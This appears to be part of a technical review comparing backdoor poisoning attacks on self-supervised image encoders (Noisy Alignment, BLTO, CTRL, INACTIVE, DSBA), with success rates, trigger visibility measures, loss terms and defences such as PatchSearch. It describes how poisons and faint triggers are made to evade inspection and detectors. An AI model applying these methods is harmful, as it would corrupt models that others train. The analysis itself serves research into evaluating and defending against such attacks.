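
### Does cut and paste match BLTO?

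The table gives Chen and colleagues' attack success rates on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images, or 0.5 per cent of the data. The last column gives an upper bound, which is the success rate for an attacker who could feed pairs of triggered and reference images directly into the victim's training.

| Victim | Patch | CorruptEncoder | Noisy Alignment | Pairs fed in directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
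| MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 55.1% | 84.8% | 97.3% |
| BYOL | 70.2% | 20.4% | 71.4% | 98.5% |
| SimSiam | 51.2% | 26.1% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| SimCLR | 33.9% | 42.1% | 64.8% | 97.7% |

Noisy Alignment beats CorruptEncoder by a wide margin, but against BYOL it barely improves on the plain patch. With SimCLR and BYOL it falls well short of the upper bound, presumably because the crops often miss. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 72.6 to 85.6 per cent of the time, about as often as feeding the pairs in directly, but it used roughly 2,500 poisoned images, a much larger share of the data.

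Whether Noisy Alignment matches BLTO depends on whose BLTO figures one uses. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment did better against every victim except BYOL, where BLTO's raw rate was slightly higher. But Sun and colleagues report much higher figures for BLTO, using twice as many poisoned images, and these would put it ahead against all three victims that both papers cover. On CIFAR-10, BLTO has the higher raw rate in both papers, but most of that rate may not depend on the poison. Noisy Alignment normally uses Saha and colleagues' patches, which rarely fool a clean encoder, so its success is much easier to attribute to the poison. The only direct comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who invented one of the two methods, so a third group's test would be stronger evidence than either set of figures.

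Cut and paste also extends easily to several targets. Chen and colleagues attacked four classes at once, each with its own patch, and succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time against SimSiam. BLTO would need four generators and four optimization runs for the same attack.

The method depends on cropping, so restricting the crops can defeat it. When Chen and colleagues made every crop cover at least 80 per cent of the image, the attack's success rate fell from 82.3 to 0.5 per cent. The encoder's accuracy also fell, from 66.1 to 42.9 per cent, so this is a poor defence in practice. It would probably work less well against BLTO, because BLTO's trigger covers the whole image and doesn't need the two crops to show different things.

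### What the attacker gets for the extra computation

A BLTO poison is an ordinary photograph of a truck with a slight perturbation across the whole image, while a Noisy Alignment poison joins an image of a truck to one of a panda, with a coloured square in the middle of the panda. Anyone who looked at the Noisy Alignment poison would notice something odd, but collages are common enough on the web that someone checking quickly might not remove it.

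PatchSearch, a defence that automatically inspects the training set for patch triggers, did surprisingly badly against Noisy Alignment. It removed 38,710 images, about 30 per cent of a MoCo v2 victim's training set, but detected fewer than half of the poisons, and the attack still succeeded 61.0 per cent of the time.

For the trigger itself, *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* reports several measures of visibility on CIFAR-10. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the average squared change per value:

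$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

in decibels, with higher values for smaller changes. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small neighbourhoods, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a trained network finds in the two images, and lower is better.

| Trigger | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
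| Patch | 0.874 | 16.2 dB | 0.0964 |
| CTRL | 0.903 | 32.4 dB | 0.0003 |
| BLTO | 0.842 | 29.7 dB | 0.0094 |

BLTO's trigger is much fainter than the patch by PSNR and LPIPS, but more visible by SSIM. SSIM averages over neighbourhoods, so it penalizes BLTO's small changes across the whole image more than the patch's drastic change to one corner. A person would surely spot the coloured patch first, so SSIM is a poor guide here. Still, the same paper classes BLTO's trigger as visible.

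BLTO's PSNR is also slightly too low for a budget of 8/255. A trigger that changed every value by the full 8 levels would score 30.1 dB, and any weaker trigger would score higher. The researchers may have used a somewhat larger budget or measured the images on a different scale. Either way, the figure suggests that BLTO's generator changes nearly every pixel by almost the maximum allowed.

CTRL's ripple is fainter than BLTO's trigger on all three measures and needs no surrogate, so a trigger can be faint without optimization. But CTRL fails when the victim blurs the images. The case for BLTO's extra computation is that it produces a trigger that is both faint and resistant to the victim's augmentations.

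The value of a faint trigger depends on who looks at the images. If the training set is a billion scraped photographs that nobody checks, an attacker gains little from hiding the poison, and cut and paste would do. Faintness matters more in a small, curated dataset, or at test time if a person might see the picture the attacker submits. Even at test time, the attacker may be able to avoid using a patch. Chen and colleagues also tried Noisy Alignment with a trigger blended into the whole picture, and success rose from 82.3 to 88.2 per cent, though they don't say how visible that trigger was.

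### Attackers who also control the training

Two later attacks optimize a faint trigger together with the encoder. In both, the attacker publishes a trained encoder, as in BadEncoder, and so doesn't have to guess how someone else will train one.

INACTIVE, the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, starts from a clean, trained encoder. The attacker updates a trigger generator and the encoder in turn. The generator minimizes

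$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disentangle}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}.$$

The stealth term keeps the triggered image close to the original, using SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS among other measures. The alignment term moves triggered images towards reference images of the target class, much like BLTO's outer objective. The disentangling term, which has no counterpart in BLTO, pushes the colours of a triggered image away from those of augmented images. The encoder's update uses the same alignment term, plus two terms that keep its embeddings of clean and reference images close to those of the original encoder.

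The disentangling term is included because, according to the paper, encoders learn to ignore triggers that resemble augmentations. A short theorem covers the extreme case, in which an encoder gives every augmented copy of an image exactly the same embedding. If the trigger is itself one of those augmentations, a cat image has the same embedding with or without it, so no backdoor is possible. Real encoders are never that consistent, so in practice such a backdoor is hard to plant but not impossible.

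*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) has the same two parts as BLTO but swaps the names of the loops, so the inner loop trains the generator and the outer loop trains the encoder. The generator is trained to match the target class's features using a smooth trigger of at most about 8/255. The encoder is trained to place triggered images near the target while leaving clean images where they were. Another term makes the embeddings of triggered images, as a group, resemble those of clean images, because several detectors look for embeddings that stand apart.

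INACTIVE's reported success averaged 99.1 per cent over six combinations of training and downstream datasets, and DSBA's ranged from 93.1 to 99.7 per cent over nine. Their triggers are fainter than BLTO's, with PSNRs of about 36 and 37 dB and SSIMs of 0.96 and 0.99. Wang, Hasan and colleagues say training takes twice as long as BadEncoder's and mention about 10 hours on one A100, but don't make clear which of the two attacks took that long.

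These success rates don't show that INACTIVE or DSBA has a better trigger than BLTO. Attackers using those two methods write the link between trigger and target directly into the encoder and can test it before release. BLTO's attacker poisons only 1 per cent of the data and depends on the link forming when someone else trains on it. INACTIVE's paper lists BLTO in a table next to its own near-perfect results, but acknowledges the different threat model. The BLTO success rates in that table match Sun and colleagues' own to the second decimal place, so they were probably copied rather than measured under the same conditions as INACTIVE's.

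An ablation of DSBA is a more useful comparison. When Wang, Hasan and colleagues removed the term that trains the encoder to place triggered images near the target, the attack still succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time. The generator could apparently push many images into the target class without much help from a backdoor, and the same may be true of BLTO. This evidence is confounded, because removing that term also removed the part that protects clean images, and accuracy dropped from 84.2 to 60.3 per cent.

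Even attacks with the same threat model are hard to compare across papers. Wang, Hasan and colleagues re-ran an attack they call IMPERATIVE, which appears to be an earlier version of INACTIVE by the same researchers. They measured 75 to 87 per cent success on the six dataset combinations shared by the two papers, while the INACTIVE paper reports 98 to nearly 100 per cent.
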